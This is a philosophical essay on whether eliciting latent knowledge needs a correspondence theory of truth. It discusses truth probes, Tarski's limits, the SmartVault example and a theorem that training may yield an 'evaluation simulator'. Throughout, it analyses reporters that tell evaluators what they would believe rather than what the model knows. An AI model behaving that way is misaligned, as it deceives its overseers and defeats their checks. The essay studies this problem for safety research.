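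### Does truth explain success?

Wright (2001), in *Minimalism, Deflationism, Pragmatism, Pluralism*, separates two deflationist claims. The first is that the T-schema captures everything there is to say about truth, and the second is that the old debates about truth are therefore about nothing substantial. Many critics attack the first claim by looking for roles of truth that the schema leaves out.

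Hilary Putnam thought truth helps to explain why people succeed. Suppose Mary wants to go to a party and believes it is at 1001 Northside Avenue. She will probably get there if her belief is true, and probably won't if the party is on Southside Avenue. If she gets there, it seems natural to say that she did so because her belief was true.

Deflationists reply that one can drop the word. Mary got there because she believed that the party was at 1001 Northside Avenue and it was at 1001 Northside Avenue. Horwich explains another case step by step:

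1. Bill wants a beer and believes that if he nods, he will get one.
2. People do what they believe will get them what they want, so Bill nods.
3. Bill's belief is true, so by the T-schema, if he nods, he will get a beer.
4. Bill gets a beer.

The argument uses truth only at the third step, where the T-schema is all it needs. The general principle that true beliefs lead to success then summarizes indefinitely many explanations of this kind, on any subject.

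Nic Damnjanovic questions whether we use the word "true" only to generalize over cases. "Metal objects conduct electricity" is also a generalization, and people take it to show that being metal helps explain why things conduct. A deflationist can answer that metals share a structure that lets electrons move through them, whereas Mary's and Bill's beliefs share no structure that leads to success. But this answer assumes that truth has no underlying nature, which is what the two sides disagree about.

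Philip Kitcher objects that deflationism seems unable to explain systematic success. A traveller with a good map finds her way on hundreds of routes, including ones that nobody has tried before. Noting, route by route, that each street was where the map showed it seems to miss why she keeps succeeding. The same is true of an AI that protects a diamond for years against thieves who keep changing their methods. The natural explanation is that its internal picture of the vault is accurate.

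The deflationist can accept that explanation and add detail to it. When an intruder is at the north door, the sensors there put the AI into a certain state, and similar mechanisms connect its other states to other parts of the vault. This explains the systematic success through sensors, training and the layout of the building, without relying on a property that all truths share. However, it does rely on a systematic match between internal states and the vault, which is much of what correspondence theorists wanted. The deflationist has to insist that this match is a fact about how this particular AI represents the vault, not a theory of truth. Someone trying to read the AI's activations is concerned with the match itself, whether or not it counts as a theory of truth.

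### What speakers owe one another

In her 1998 paper *Deflating Truth*, Misak objected that the T-schema leaves out the commitments she thinks come with asserting something. Someone could accept every instance of the schema without knowing that asserting "The bridge is safe" makes them answerable for that claim.

Bar-On and Simmons develop a related objection from Frege's view that to assert something is to present it as true. If "true" adds nothing, the deflationist should be able to delete it, but that leaves "to assert something is to present it". This is wrong, because people can also present a claim as a guess or a remote possibility. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had suggested the reverse explanation, that to call a claim true is just to assert it. But someone who says "If it is true that the bridge is unsafe, we should close it" uses "true" without asserting that the bridge is unsafe.

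A better reply for the deflationist is to explain assertion without mentioning truth, using Misak's own list of commitments. Someone who asserts that the bridge is safe is committed to giving other people reasons, while someone who is only guessing is not. This description of assertion does not use the word "true", so the deflationist can accept it and keep her thin account of truth. Misak would answer that an account of truth has to include these commitments, because nobody understands truth without understanding them.

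Huw Price's objection, in *Truth as Convenient Friction* (2003), is harder to answer in this way because it concerns the standards by which speakers criticize one another. He distinguishes three:

- Sincerity: it is incorrect to assert that p if you do not believe that p.
- Justification: it is incorrect to assert that p if you lack adequate grounds for believing it.
- Truth: it is incorrect to assert that p if not p.

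Price imagines a community, the Mo'ans, who follow only the first two. If two Mo'ans sincerely and justifiably disagree about whether a well is safe, they have no more reason to resolve the disagreement than two diners who have ordered different dishes. A purely disquotational word "true" would not give them a reason, because each would only be repeating her own claim by calling it true.

A deflationist can point out that the third standard does not contain the word "true". For example, it is incorrect to say that the well is safe if it isn't, and "assert only what is true" generalizes over such instances. Price can accept this wording, but he is right that the T-schema does not explain why anyone should follow the standard. The Mo'ans could accept every instance of the schema and still see nothing wrong with a justified mistake.

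Price proposes no hidden nature of truth, and his view gives a network no more of a truth property to detect than Horwich's does. But it does give people a reason to object to a human simulator. A careful person who watched the doctored video may be justified in believing the simulator's answer, "The diamond is there." The answer is still incorrect by Price's third standard, because the diamond is not there.

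### A sentence every probe gets wrong

The T-schema also leads to a proof that no probe can be right about every sentence. The proof is based on the liar paradox, which concerns sentences such as "This sentence is not true". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox*, medieval logicians such as Buridan studied the paradox extensively.

In the 1930s Alfred Tarski used the paradox to prove a theorem about formal languages that can express arithmetic. We can number every sentence in such a language and then use statements about numbers to describe sentences. We write #S for the number of sentence S. Suppose the language contains a formula True(n) that holds exactly when n is the number of a true sentence.

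1. By the T-schema, True(#S) if and only if S, for every sentence S of the language.
2. For any property of numbers that the language can express, one can construct a sentence that holds if and only if its own number has that property. Logicians call this the diagonal lemma.
3. Apply the lemma to the property of not being the number of a true sentence. This gives a sentence L such that L if and only if not True(#L).
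4. By line 1, True(#L) if and only if L.
5. So L if and only if not L, which is a contradiction. The language therefore contains no such formula.

Abel Jansma, a scientist who works on complex systems, applied this argument to probes in *Truth is not a direction*, a July 2026 post on his website. The argument requires only a language that can describe the probe and its outputs, as English can (Jansma, 2026). It applies whether or not the probe is linear.

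Fix a model, a probe and a threshold, and let G be the sentence "The probe does not classify this sentence as true." The probe will produce some output:

| The probe classifies G as | G is then | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True | False | The probe is wrong |
| False | True | The probe is wrong |
| Neither | True | The probe has missed a truth |

The last row applies to probes that don't have to label every statement true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) introduces one that sorts statements into true, false or neither. Such a probe can avoid mislabeling G, but it still can't label G correctly.

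Unlike the liar sentence, G is not paradoxical once the probe has run. Tarski's proof shows that a certain formula does not exist, but the probe does exist and gives a definite output, so G is either true or false. A contradiction would arise only if the probe were also always right.

Jansma considers replacing true and false with degrees of truth, or scores, from 0 to 1. If "This sentence is not true" has score x, it must also have score 1 − x, so x is ½ and there is no contradiction. But a contradiction still arises for "This sentence has a truth score below 0.5". A score below 0.5 would make the sentence completely true, so it should score 1, while a score of 0.5 or more would make it completely false, so it should score 0. The only way to exclude such sentences is to forbid exact statements about scores. Ordinary probes also output numbers between 0 and 1, but these are not degrees of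 truth in this sense.

He also tested the argument on a small probe for the model Qwen3.5-4B. After training on 120 labelled sentences, the probe classified 94 per cent of 36 new ones correctly. Its scores for sentences like G varied with no apparent pattern. Self-reference alone did not cause this, since the probe correctly classified "This sentence is written in English".

Among the 36 sentences, the probe made mistakes only on arithmetic ones, such as "five times seven is thirty-five". These mistakes limit the probe more seriously than anything that follows from Tarski, because people want to know about arithmetic and seldom need a probe to classify sentences about its own output. Anyone who wants to know whether G is true can check how the probe classified it. A second probe could also classify G correctly, although it would fail on a similar sentence about itself.

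People are subject to the same limit. Nobody can correctly accept the sentence "Nobody accepts this sentence", even if it is true. This limit does not stop people from finding out whether a well is safe, and the sentence "The diamond is in the vault" does not mention a probe. Jansma expects truth probes to remain useful for understanding models and noticing bad behaviour early. His argument rules out a probe that is right about everything, and it holds on any theory of truth that accepts the T-schema for sentences like G.

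## Does eliciting latent knowledge need correspondence truth?

Christiano and colleagues limit eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) to questions about something "out there" that people can easily understand, such as whether the diamond is still in the SmartVault. They do not regard such questions as philosophically difficult.

ELK needs the correspondence theory only if some part of the problem, or of its solution, makes no sense without it. Talk of things "out there" suggests that theory, but deflationists and followers of Peirce can also ask whether the diamond is still in the vault.

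### A correspondence in a footnote

The direct translator reports what a person watching the video should believe, and the human simulator reports what she would believe. Christiano and colleagues mean what she should believe given everything the predictor has worked out. "Should" could mislead here, because someone who has seen a convincing video should, on her own evidence, believe that the diamond is there.

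"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" cannot say in general how the translator gets from the predictor's variables to the person's, but a footnote gives a reason to expect that a right way exists. The predictor and the person both predict events well, presumably because each one's network of variables has a "real" correspondence with the world. The translator joins these correspondences. For example, a certain pattern in the predictor's variables corresponds to a diamond on the pedestal, and so does the value "inside the SmartVault" in the person's network, so the translator turns that pattern into that value. The report adds that a better philosophical understanding of this relationship might help to solve ELK but may not be necessary.

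This kind of correspondence relates a representation to what it represents, as a dot on a map relates to a town. The correspondence theory of truth adds that to be true is to stand in such a relation. A deflationist can accept that the dot stands for the town and the pattern for the diamond, and still hold that "It is true that the diamond is on the pedestal" means only that the diamond is on the pedestal.

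### When a model counts as knowing

Christiano and colleagues do not define knowledge. Instead, they list features that together strongly suggest that a model gave one answer while knowing that another was better. Let Z be the fact in question, here whether the diamond is on the pedestal:

- The question is unambiguously about Z, and the two answers are very different.
- Z has observable effects, which people roughly understand.
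- The model understands how people use the relevant words, and it would answer correctly where people can judge Z correctly, if doing so lowered its loss.
- Z matters to the loss, because different outputs would have been best if Z had been different.
- Some feature of the model's computation reliably varies with Z, and the model achieves a lower loss because it does.
- In the case at hand, that feature makes the model's output fit the world much better than it would have fitted a world in which the model's answer was right.

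These conditions are easy to apply to a clumsy theft, where a forecast of an empty pedestal would have been wrong if the diamond had stayed. They are harder to apply to a perfect fake, because the camera shows the same picture whether or not the diamond is there, so the forecast would have been just as good if nobody had touched the diamond. The predictor has to keep track of the fake, since without it the camera would have shown an empty pedestal after the theft. This doesn't establish that the predictor also registers the diamond's absence, although Christiano and colleagues think it very likely does.

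They have good reason to require more than a correlation. In the essay series *The accumulation of knowledge*, Flint (2021) argues that knowledge is more than resemblance between a map and a territory, and more than mutual information, a statistical measure of how much one thing reveals about another. A clever enough chemist might work out a good deal of chemistry from an ordinary rock, but the rock does not contain chemical knowledge as a textbook does. Likewise, a number in the activations might happen to vary with the diamond's position without influencing the forecast. The list excludes such a number because the model does not use it.

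The conditions require a fact that could have been otherwise and that affects other things, but none of them contains the word "true" or "corresponds". A correspondence theorist will call such a fact a portion of reality, but a deflationist can just say "if the diamond had been on the pedestal". A follower of Peirce should especially like the condition about observable effects, since it resembles Peirce's pragmatic maxim.

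Christiano and colleagues write that until someone solves ELK, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". This does not commit them to a consensus theory of truth. The people who judge an example have read the whole story, including the sentence in which thieves swap the diamond, so they know more than the people in the story who see only the video. With a real vault, nobody has such an account to read. The judges are also assessing whether the predictor knew about the swap, and their judgement serves as a test.

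### Miasma and the poisoned guests

People may also ask about something that does not exist. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that attributes flu to viruses, while its users attribute flu to miasma, or bad air. If ten people fall ill after a party, and miasma is the only explanation the users have for such outbreaks, the reporter should answer that miasma was present. But if a bioterrorist found the guest list and poisoned everyone on it, the reporter should not say that miasma was present, even though people might blame it again.

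Taken literally, "Miasma was present" is false at both parties on every theory of truth. Nothing in the room fits the statement, investigators would eventually give up the idea of miasma, and a deflationist who does not believe in miasma will deny that there was any. If "miasma" instead refers to whatever causes outbreaks of this kind, the reporter's answer about the first party is true on every theory. Choosing between these readings requires a theory of what the word means.

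When people use a concept to explain a pattern, Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to match that concept with whatever produces the pattern. The answer then depends only partly on what people believe, because a human simulator would blame miasma at both parties, while the translator would blame it only at the first. So the two reporters can differ even when neither answer is literally true.

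Christiano and colleagues would not count a mistake about miasma against a proposed solution, because people's idea of miasma is too vague to support unambiguous answers. But a similar mismatch could affect ordinary concepts. An AI might describe the world as constantly changing fields, with no lasting objects. If someone asks it whether this is the chair she sat on a minute ago, it should still answer yes, but if somebody has replaced the chair with a copy, it should not say that nothing has happened to the chair.

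### Three changes in a vault

If the predictor is right about a theft that people cannot detect, the translator's answer is true and the simulator's is false on all four theories of truth. On the correspondence theory, only the translator's answer matches what happened in the vault. On Peirce's theory, the translator gives the opinion that inquiry would eventually reach, while the simulator gives one that inquiry would overturn. On Habermas's theory of 1973, the translator gives the answer people would agree on if they had the relevant evidence and could discuss it freely, while the simulator repeats what deceived people would say. For a deflationist, the translator is right simply because the diamond is gone.

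This assumes that the predictor is right. If it is wrong, even a perfect translation of its conclusions will be false on any of these theories.

The theories differ on some changes in the vault but not others. In the simplest case, thieves swap the diamond for a piece of glass. Anyone who weighed or scratched the glass would discover the swap, so "The diamond has gone" is true under all four theories.

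Next, suppose a robot takes the diamond out of the vault at noon, leaves a fake, and brings the diamond back at one. A fire then destroys the robot, the fake and all the records, and no other trace survives. The claim that the diamond was out at half past twelve is now a buried secret. It is true on the correspondence theory, and a deflationist can also call it true, because the diamond was out. But if truth is what inquiry would settle on from now on, neither the claim nor its denial is true.

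ELK covers such cases only if the predictor had information about the loan, since otherwise it had no latent knowledge to elicit. If it forecast the loan from the robot's planned actions, for example, its activations contained that information. An investigator who could read them could have recovered the fact, so it was not yet a buried secret when the reporter answered. Peirce's definition therefore does worst in cases that ELK mostly leaves out. But the definition still implies that if somebody deletes the activations and the plan after the fire, "The diamond was out" goes from true to not true, even though deleting files cannot change where the diamond was.

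The third change is one that people lack the concepts to describe. In 1763, people used the word "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that nobody could yet tell apart. Suppose a vault in that year holds jadeite, and an AI's machinery turns it into nephrite. If the owners ask whether the jade is still there, both reporters answer yes, and they are right on every theory. The owners cannot ask whether the jadeite has turned into nephrite.

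| Claim | Correspondence | Peirce's definition | Habermas in 1973 | Deflationism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a swap that leaves traces: "The diamond has gone" | True | True | True | True |
| After a loan that leaves none: "The diamond was out at 12:30" | True | Not true, if inquiry starts after the traces have gone | Not true, if nobody in the discussion could have evidence | True |
| After a change people cannot describe: "The jadeite has become nephrite" | True | True, if inquiry would come to distinguish the minerals | True, if the participants would come to distinguish them | True, but only someone who understands the sentence can call it so |

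Christiano and colleagues accept that a reporter may leave out events that people have no concepts for, or attribute them to chance. In one of their examples, Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says "7" because tiny machines in his brain nudged a neuron. "Randomness" is an acceptable explanation, since people know little about the detailed chemistry of neurons. But suppose machines have replaced the part of his brain that recalls facts, and when Alice asks for the capital of France, he answers "Paris". It would be wrong to say he gave this answer because he learned it in school.

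By the same standard, the reporter may tell the owners that the jade is still there, but may not tell them that nothing has happened to it. If they valued the stone for a property that only jadeite has, the true answer will not help them much. A warning that something beyond their understanding has happened would help them more. No theory of truth provides such a warning, because the problem is that their language lacks separate words for the two kinds of jade.

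### Comparing beliefs with beliefs

In *ELK Thought Dump*, Abram Demski (2022) considers meaning the central problem of ELK and cares about truth only as a way to understand meaning. He complains that the T-schema does not help him do so. If "true" names a correspondence between beliefs and the world, the schema uses the word without explaining the correspondence. Someone can accept that "The moon is made of blue cheese" is true if and only if the moon is made of blue cheese, and still not know which of a predictor's activations concern the moon. A deflationist would agree, and would add that the schema was never meant to explain meaning.

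Philosophers sometimes study the correspondence between language and reality by imagining a radical interpreter, who knows all the relevant facts and has to work out what a language means. Demski thinks this simplifies too much, because the interpreter sees reality "directly", without describing it in any language, and it is unclear what that would involve. Formalizing the idea mathematically would require choosing a format for reality, such as particles or fields, so the resulting theory of meaning would depend on a guess about what the world is made of.

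Demski therefore replaces the interpreter with Alice, an ordinary agent who wants to know which of Bob's beliefs are true. She can compare his beliefs only with her own. If they both believe that a well is safe, she will call his belief true, and she will be wrong about that only if she is wrong about the well.

A commenter objected that this covers agreement between Alice and Bob but not whether Bob's beliefs correspond to reality. The objection is correct, and Demski writes that the idea of truth independent of any agent still needs explaining. Like anyone who labels a dataset, Alice is limited in how she can check a belief, but that doesn't mean a belief is true because she shares it.

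According to Demski, a system that learns only to predict its own observations develops something like a private language. People avoid this problem by using words that work from many points of view, such as "west" instead of "left". If Alice and Bob both translate their beliefs into such a shared language, Alice can check whether their beliefs match by comparing the translations. A reporter has to translate the predictor's private description into the language people share. Demski notes that this leaves open what makes a translation good.

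A good translation might be one that matches causes and effects. In a computer model of a hurricane, changing the air pressure at one point has much the same consequences as it would in the real storm. Researchers might therefore look inside the predictor for computations whose causal structure matches people's models of hurricanes. This fails when a system reasons from effects back to causes. For example, a detective who infers a burglary from a broken window thinks of the window first, although the burglary caused the damage.

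Another answer uses Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that a person knows that p if p is true, she believes it, she would not believe it if it were false, and she would believe it if it were true. Demski tests the theory on a row of dominoes. The predictor sees someone push the first one, knows that nothing will interfere, and concludes that the last one will fall. If something had held the last domino upright, the predictor would still have expected it to fall, so on one reading of "would" the predictor does not know that it will fall. On that reading, a predictor also would not know about a theft it has forecast from the thieves' plans.

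Demski prefers to use probabilities, and asks how reliably "the reporter says that p" goes together with p. Suppose that thieves strike in 20 of 200 runs, and the reporter announces 19 of the thefts and raises 2 false alarms. The probability that it announces a theft is then 0.95 when there is one and about 0.01 when there isn't. A human simulator could achieve the same figures in training, where every theft is clumsy, and later miss 20 out of 20 thefts that people cannot detect. Demski warns that a high correlation in training may not last once the system is in use. Stating these figures only requires comparing what the reporter says with what the thieves do.

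In a comment below the essay, Demski, who says he has not read deeply on pragmatism, describes it as the view that "knowledge is whatever the scientific community eventually agrees on". He concludes that a pragmatist would rule out on principle any case where the predictor's knowledge goes beyond human science. This follows only if "human science" means everything that inquiry could ever discover. In Christiano and colleagues' examples, the predictor goes beyond what people can discover on a limited budget. It might use a fact about transistors that physicists will not discover for another 500 years. A follower of Peirce can say that the predictor knows this fact, because inquiry would eventually discover it, and has to rule out only knowledge that no inquiry could ever reach.

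### An interpretation that makes the teacher right

Logicians have an exact notion of truth that need not involve the real world. They choose a set of objects and decide which word stands for which object or property, and these choices determine which sentences are true. They can also start from a list of sentences and look for an interpretation that makes them all true.

Training a reporter on a teacher's answers can amount to a search of the second kind, with parts of the predictor's network as the objects. Suppose that feature A is 1 when the predictor accepts that the diamond is on the pedestal, and feature B is 1 when it expects the camera to show a diamond. The training data contain three cases, and the teacher gets the last one wrong:

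| Case | Feature A | Feature B | Teacher: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Clumsy theft | 0 | 0 | No |
| Swap that the teacher misses | 0 | 1 | Yes |

If the reporter interprets "The diamond is there" as feature A, the teacher's last answer is false. If it interprets the sentence as feature B, all three answers are true, so training favours B. The resulting reporter never misstates the value of the feature it reads, but it interprets the sentence wrongly. It is easy for answers to be true under some interpretation, because a network with billions of numbers allows a great many interpretations.

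A reporter could even make up its dictionary while answering questions. Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", is true under some interpretation, and logicians know procedures for constructing one. A reporter might therefore predict what the teacher would say and then construct an interpretation that makes it true, which would make a human simulator look like a translator. Gödel's theorem does not guarantee that the interpretation can use only the finite set of numbers in a particular network, so it makes this danger plausible but does not prove that it will arise.

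More training data would eliminate many accidental interpretations, because two features of the world rarely vary together exactly. A penalty for complicated dictionaries would eliminate others. But the intended interpretation may not be the only one left, and every mistake the teacher makes counts against the intended one. The predictor also can't object to a bad interpretation the way speakers of a human language can object to a bad translation.

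It is better to train the reporter to give the predictor's beliefs, right or wrong, under the intended interpretation than to require its answers to match the facts. Requiring the facts would change the task, because a reporter that gives the facts does not reveal what the predictor believes when the predictor is wrong about the vault. Building such a reporter would also mean doing the science that the predictor was supposed to have done already. The owners care more about the diamond than about the predictor's beliefs, but they have good reason to want those beliefs if the predictor understands the vault better than they do.

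Matching the facts would not always identify the intended interpretation. Without its labels, a model of the solar system might be mistaken for a model of an atom. A symbol's history can help identify what it refers to. "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and other people learned it from them. Researchers could follow a predictor through training and note when a part that responds to diamonds first appears. They could also train the reporter on the judgements of experts who study the network's internals, instead of on a teacher who sees only the video. The reporter would copy the experts' mistakes, but this training would encourage it to use the predictor's structure.

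### An impossibility theorem

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state ELK as a mathematical problem. They describe a system's environment with a causal influence diagram, a network of variables in which arrows show causes and special nodes stand for the system's decisions and rewards. In their first example, a system reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements, but nobody measures it, so the developers cannot make the reward depend directly on whether the sun was shining.

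They distinguish the true model of the environment, M\*, from the system's own model, Mᴬ. If the question is about a variable Y, then:

- The answer y is truthful if Y = y in M\*.
- The answer y is honest if, for every possible value ŷ, Prᴬ(Y = y | observations) ≥ Prᴬ(Y = ŷ | observations).

Prᴬ is the probability according to the system's own model, so an honest answer is the system's best guess. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference between honest and truthful answers with a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time. If the linesmen wrongly report that a player is offside and the referee repeats it, he is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers coincide for a sufficiently capable system whose observations are enough to determine the answer.

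Rewarding true answers requires someone to decide which answers are true. Suppose the system gets a reward of 1 when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess about Y, and 0 when it doesn't. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally is dishonest, because honest answers would sometimes get no reward. Friedl and colleagues call such a system an evaluation simulator, a more general version of the human simulator.

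Their main theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The proof compares two goals, giving the best-supported answer about Y and matching E:

1. In training, the evaluator is always right, so the same answers achieve both goals.
2. A system that aims to match E therefore performs perfectly in training.
3. In some other situation the evaluator is wrong, and there the system gives the evaluator's wrong answer.
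4. If the training method has no preference among systems that perform perfectly in training, it may produce this one.

For example, an engineer might correctly label 1,000 pieces of code as working or faulty. A system that predicts whether code works and a system that predicts what the engineer will say could both match all 1,000 labels. They give different answers only when the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

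The title overstates the theorem, which shows that training may produce a simulator, not that it is likely to. The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the training method does not favour some perfectly performing systems over others. It does not cover a method that examines the system's internal computation and rejects simulators, or one that happens to favour honest systems because they are simpler. The result about an evaluator who makes mistakes in training relies on further technical conditions, including that the system's answers affect only its reward.

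Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers use the same variables and that each question clearly refers to one of them. This sets aside the problems of miasma and jade. They acknowledge this, and ask what an honest answer would be if the question concerned a variable that matches nothing in the system's model.

Truth enters the theorem only as the value of a variable in M\*. The variable has a value even if nobody could discover it. Someone who adopts Peirce's definition of truth would deny this for buried secrets, but could use the same proof with a variable that leaves traces. The proof does require that Y and E can differ. If truth were whatever the evaluator decided, they could not differ and the theorem would never apply. Nor would it apply to Peirce's inquirers at the end of inquiry, since by his definition they make no mistakes. But developers don't have access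 to those inquirers, so even on Peirce's theory they have to worry about mistakes by the evaluators they do have.

### Tracking truth without defining it

In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) studies what helps a system get things right and deliberately leaves open what truth is. On his account, the correspondence theory explains what a statement must match to be true, but not how the facts can influence what a system says.

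His example is the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A laboratory might produce it with a calibrated instrument, while a language model might produce it because such figures are common in laboratory reports. The sentence is true under the same conditions in both cases, but a different amount of lead would have changed only the laboratory's figure.

Reynolds looks at a model together with whatever records, tools, sensors and reviewers are available for a task, and calls the whole an arrangement. An arrangement has corrective control if it can detect and repair new errors. In the SmartVault, this would require five things:

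- Information about the diamond has to reach the arrangement.
- The arrangement has to be able to register that something is wrong.
- The check must not simply repeat the error it is supposed to catch.
- The discrepancy has to be specific enough to guide a response.
- Somebody or something has to be able to act on it in time.

A second camera on the same hacked circuit fails the third condition. A scale with its own wiring might meet it, unless the thieves have matched the diamond's weight. If the guards ignore every alarm, the arrangement fails the last condition, however good its sensors are.

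These conditions also distinguish the two reporters, because the human simulator repeats the camera's errors, while the direct translator can be right when the camera is wrong. The translator is a useful check on the camera for the same reason a scale is, and we can explain this without a theory of truth.

Reynolds adds that a system can accurately track the wrong thing. A model trained on raters' approval may become excellent at predicting what they like while its statements become less accurate. His conditions apply to approval as well as to diamonds, so anyone using them has to specify first what the system is supposed to track. "Whether the diamond is on the pedestal" is an adequate specification, provided the translation from the model's states is right.

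His framework is still largely a proposal. He predicts, for example, that giving a medical system access to records will help it answer questions about guidelines, while giving it a measuring tool will help it answer questions about a particular patient. So far he has tried his method of analysis only on simulated data, which cannot show that his distinctions predict how real systems behave.

### Independence and translation

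The predictor's success is a good reason to think that ELK needs correspondence truth. The predictor forecasts the video correctly for plans that nobody has tried, which is hard to explain unless, as Christiano and colleagues say, its variables correspond to things in the vault. A second reason is that the correspondence theory explains why most people would say that the diamond that left the vault for an hour was out at half past twelve, even if no inquiry could ever show it.

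However, a deflationist can accept that this predictor's states match this vault without basing a theory of truth on that match. She can also say that the diamond was out, because it was out. The borrowed diamond case counts against Peirce's definition, but it does not favour correspondence over deflationism.

The correspondence theory is also of little use to someone building a reporter, because knowing that true beliefs correspond to reality does not help her work out which of the predictor's states are about the diamond. The obvious ways to define correspondence, such as resemblance, correlation or matching causes, each run into the difficulties that Flint and Demski describe.

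Mathematics gives another reason to doubt that ELK needs correspondence truth. People may want to ask a model whether a very large number is prime, and if ELK needed correspondence, there would have to be mathematical facts for the answer to correspond to. Demski points out that applying the correspondence theory to mathematics leads to platonism, the view that mathematical facts are part of reality. Platonism may be right, but people can ask about the number without settling that, and a reporter that repeats a mathematician's mistake is a bad reporter whether or not numbers exist.

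ELK does need the correct answer to be independent of the evaluators' judgement. It must be possible for the diamond to be gone even when the evaluators, with the time and equipment they have, would say it is there. All four theories allow this. The views that rule it out are those on which the evaluators' verdict determines the correct answer, such as Arai and Tsugawa's proposal to base truth for a language model on its interaction with people.

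A reporter that tosses a coin is independent of the evaluators, so eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) requires more than independence. The reporter's answer must also be a correct translation of the information the predictor has computed. Correct translation might still require something like correspondence. If a correct translation preserves truth conditions, and a sentence has truth conditions because its words refer to things, then ELK relies on a relation between representations and the world.

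A deflationist has to explain translation through use instead, which works well in some cases. Demski imagines someone who writes "@" wherever others write "2" and follows the same rules. It seems clear that "@" means 2. Philosophers disagree about whether use is also enough for words that refer to objects in the world.

Researchers may not need to resolve this dispute to find a good translation. Scholars deciphered Egyptian hieroglyphs without a settled theory of meaning, but they had the Rosetta Stone, which carries the same decree in Greek. The easy cases in the vault give researchers a similar parallel text. But "The diamond is there" and "The camera shows a diamond" fit these cases equally well, so researchers also need evidence about how the predictor uses the state when only one of them is true.

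## Could a truth direction track idealized agreement?

When a probe finds a direction that fits a set of labels, at least four different targets could explain the fit. For a statement p, they are:

- Truth (T): whether p is true.
- Actual consensus (C): whether people, or a group such as current experts, now accept p.
- Idealized consensus (I): whether people would accept p after inquiry or discussion under specified better conditions.
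- The model's own credence (B): the probability that the model assigns to p, from 0 to 1.

T, C and I are facts about the world outside the model, so the model's activations can hold only estimates of them. B is the model's estimate of T. Its estimate of C is what it predicts people would say about p now, and its estimate of I is what it predicts they would say if they had investigated properly. A direction that tracked I would therefore reflect the model's mistakes, just as one that tracked B would.

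Buried secrets are a good reason to distinguish T from I, though someone who takes Peirce's account as a definition will say they are the same.

### A thousand statements

Suppose the makers of a dataset label 1,000 statements "true" or "false" according to current opinion. Current opinion is right about 940 of them, and further inquiry would confirm it. It is wrong about another 40, but inquiry would correct it. Inquiry would never settle the last 20 because the evidence is lost, and current opinion happens to be right about 10 of those.

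A perfect truth-tracker agrees with the labels on the 940 and on 10 of the last 20. It disagrees on the 40 mistakes and the other 10, so it scores 95 per cent, while a consensus-tracker scores 100 per cent.

To include B, suppose the model agrees with current opinion about the 940 and has worked out 30 of the 40 mistakes. On the last 20 it can only guess. It gets 10 right and agrees with the labels on 10.

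| What the probe tracks | Statements on which it matches the labels | Statements on which it matches the truth |
|---|---|---|
| T | 950 | 1,000 |
| C | 1,000 | 950 |
| I | 940, with no verdict on 20 | 980, with no verdict on 20 |
| B | 960 | 980 |

A researcher who kept the highest-scoring probe would discard the one that tracks truth perfectly. Logistic regression has the same bias, because its loss measures disagreement with the labels. If both probes assign 99 per cent probability to every answer they favour, the total loss is about 10 for the probe that tracks consensus and about 240 for the one that tracks truth. Nearly all of that 240 comes from the 50 statements on which the truth-tracking probe disagrees with the labels.

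The researcher could distinguish between probes with the same score by having experts re-examine the cases where each probe disagrees with the labels. Among the truth-tracker's 50 "errors", the experts would find that the label was wrong in 40 cases and would be unable to settle the other 10. If a careless consensus-tracker also scored 95 per cent, but made its 50 errors at random, they would find only about two wrong labels among them.

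Nobody can list today's 40 mistakes in advance, but past mistakes are easy to find. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used claims that people once accepted but that are false by today's standards, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves. Like the continental drift example, these claims separate a past consensus from today's, but they can't separate today's consensus from I.

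### What a network would have to compute

To estimate whether people would come to accept p, a network needs an estimate of whether p is true and an estimate of how well inquiry would work on p. Let a be the probability that inquiry would lead people to accept p if p is true, and b the probability that it would lead them to accept p if p is false. Adding the two ways in which they could come to accept it gives:

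P(I accepts p) = a·P(p) + b·P(not p)

Here P(p) is B, the model's own credence. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.7 to the claim that the Mill Lane well contains arsenic. Chemists with good equipment would almost certainly find out whether it does, so let a be 0.98 and b be 0.01. Then the probability that they would accept the claim is 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.689, almost the same as B.

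Another example is the claim that it rained at Mill Lane on 4 November 1412. Novembers there are wet, so the model again gives the claim a probability of 0.7, but nobody recorded the weather and no trace of it remains. If a falls to 0.05, the probability that people would accept the claim is 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.038. With the same a and b, the probability that they would accept "It did not rain" is 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.022, so they would most probably accept neither.

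Inquiry can also reach a false conclusion instead of stalling. The villagers of 1700, who had no test for arsenic, would have agreed in a fair discussion that the well was safe whether or not it was. For the claim "The well is safe", a might be 0.98 and b 0.97.

| Claim and conditions | B | a | b | P(I accepts the claim) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The well contains arsenic; modern chemists investigate | 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.689 |
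| It rained on 4 November 1412; the evidence is lost | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.038 |
| The well is safe; the villagers of 1700 hold a fair discussion | 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.973 |

I and B nearly coincide where inquiry is reliable and differ where it would stall or err. The third row also shows that I depends on which ideal conditions are assumed. A direction that tracked the verdict of a fair discussion of the available evidence would differ from one that tracked the verdict of unlimited investigation, so anyone looking for I has to specify the conditions.

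If Peirce's account defines truth, then a is 1 and b is 0 for every claim, and the formula always returns B. But on that view neither "It rained" nor "It did not rain" is true, so the model should not give them probabilities that sum to 1.

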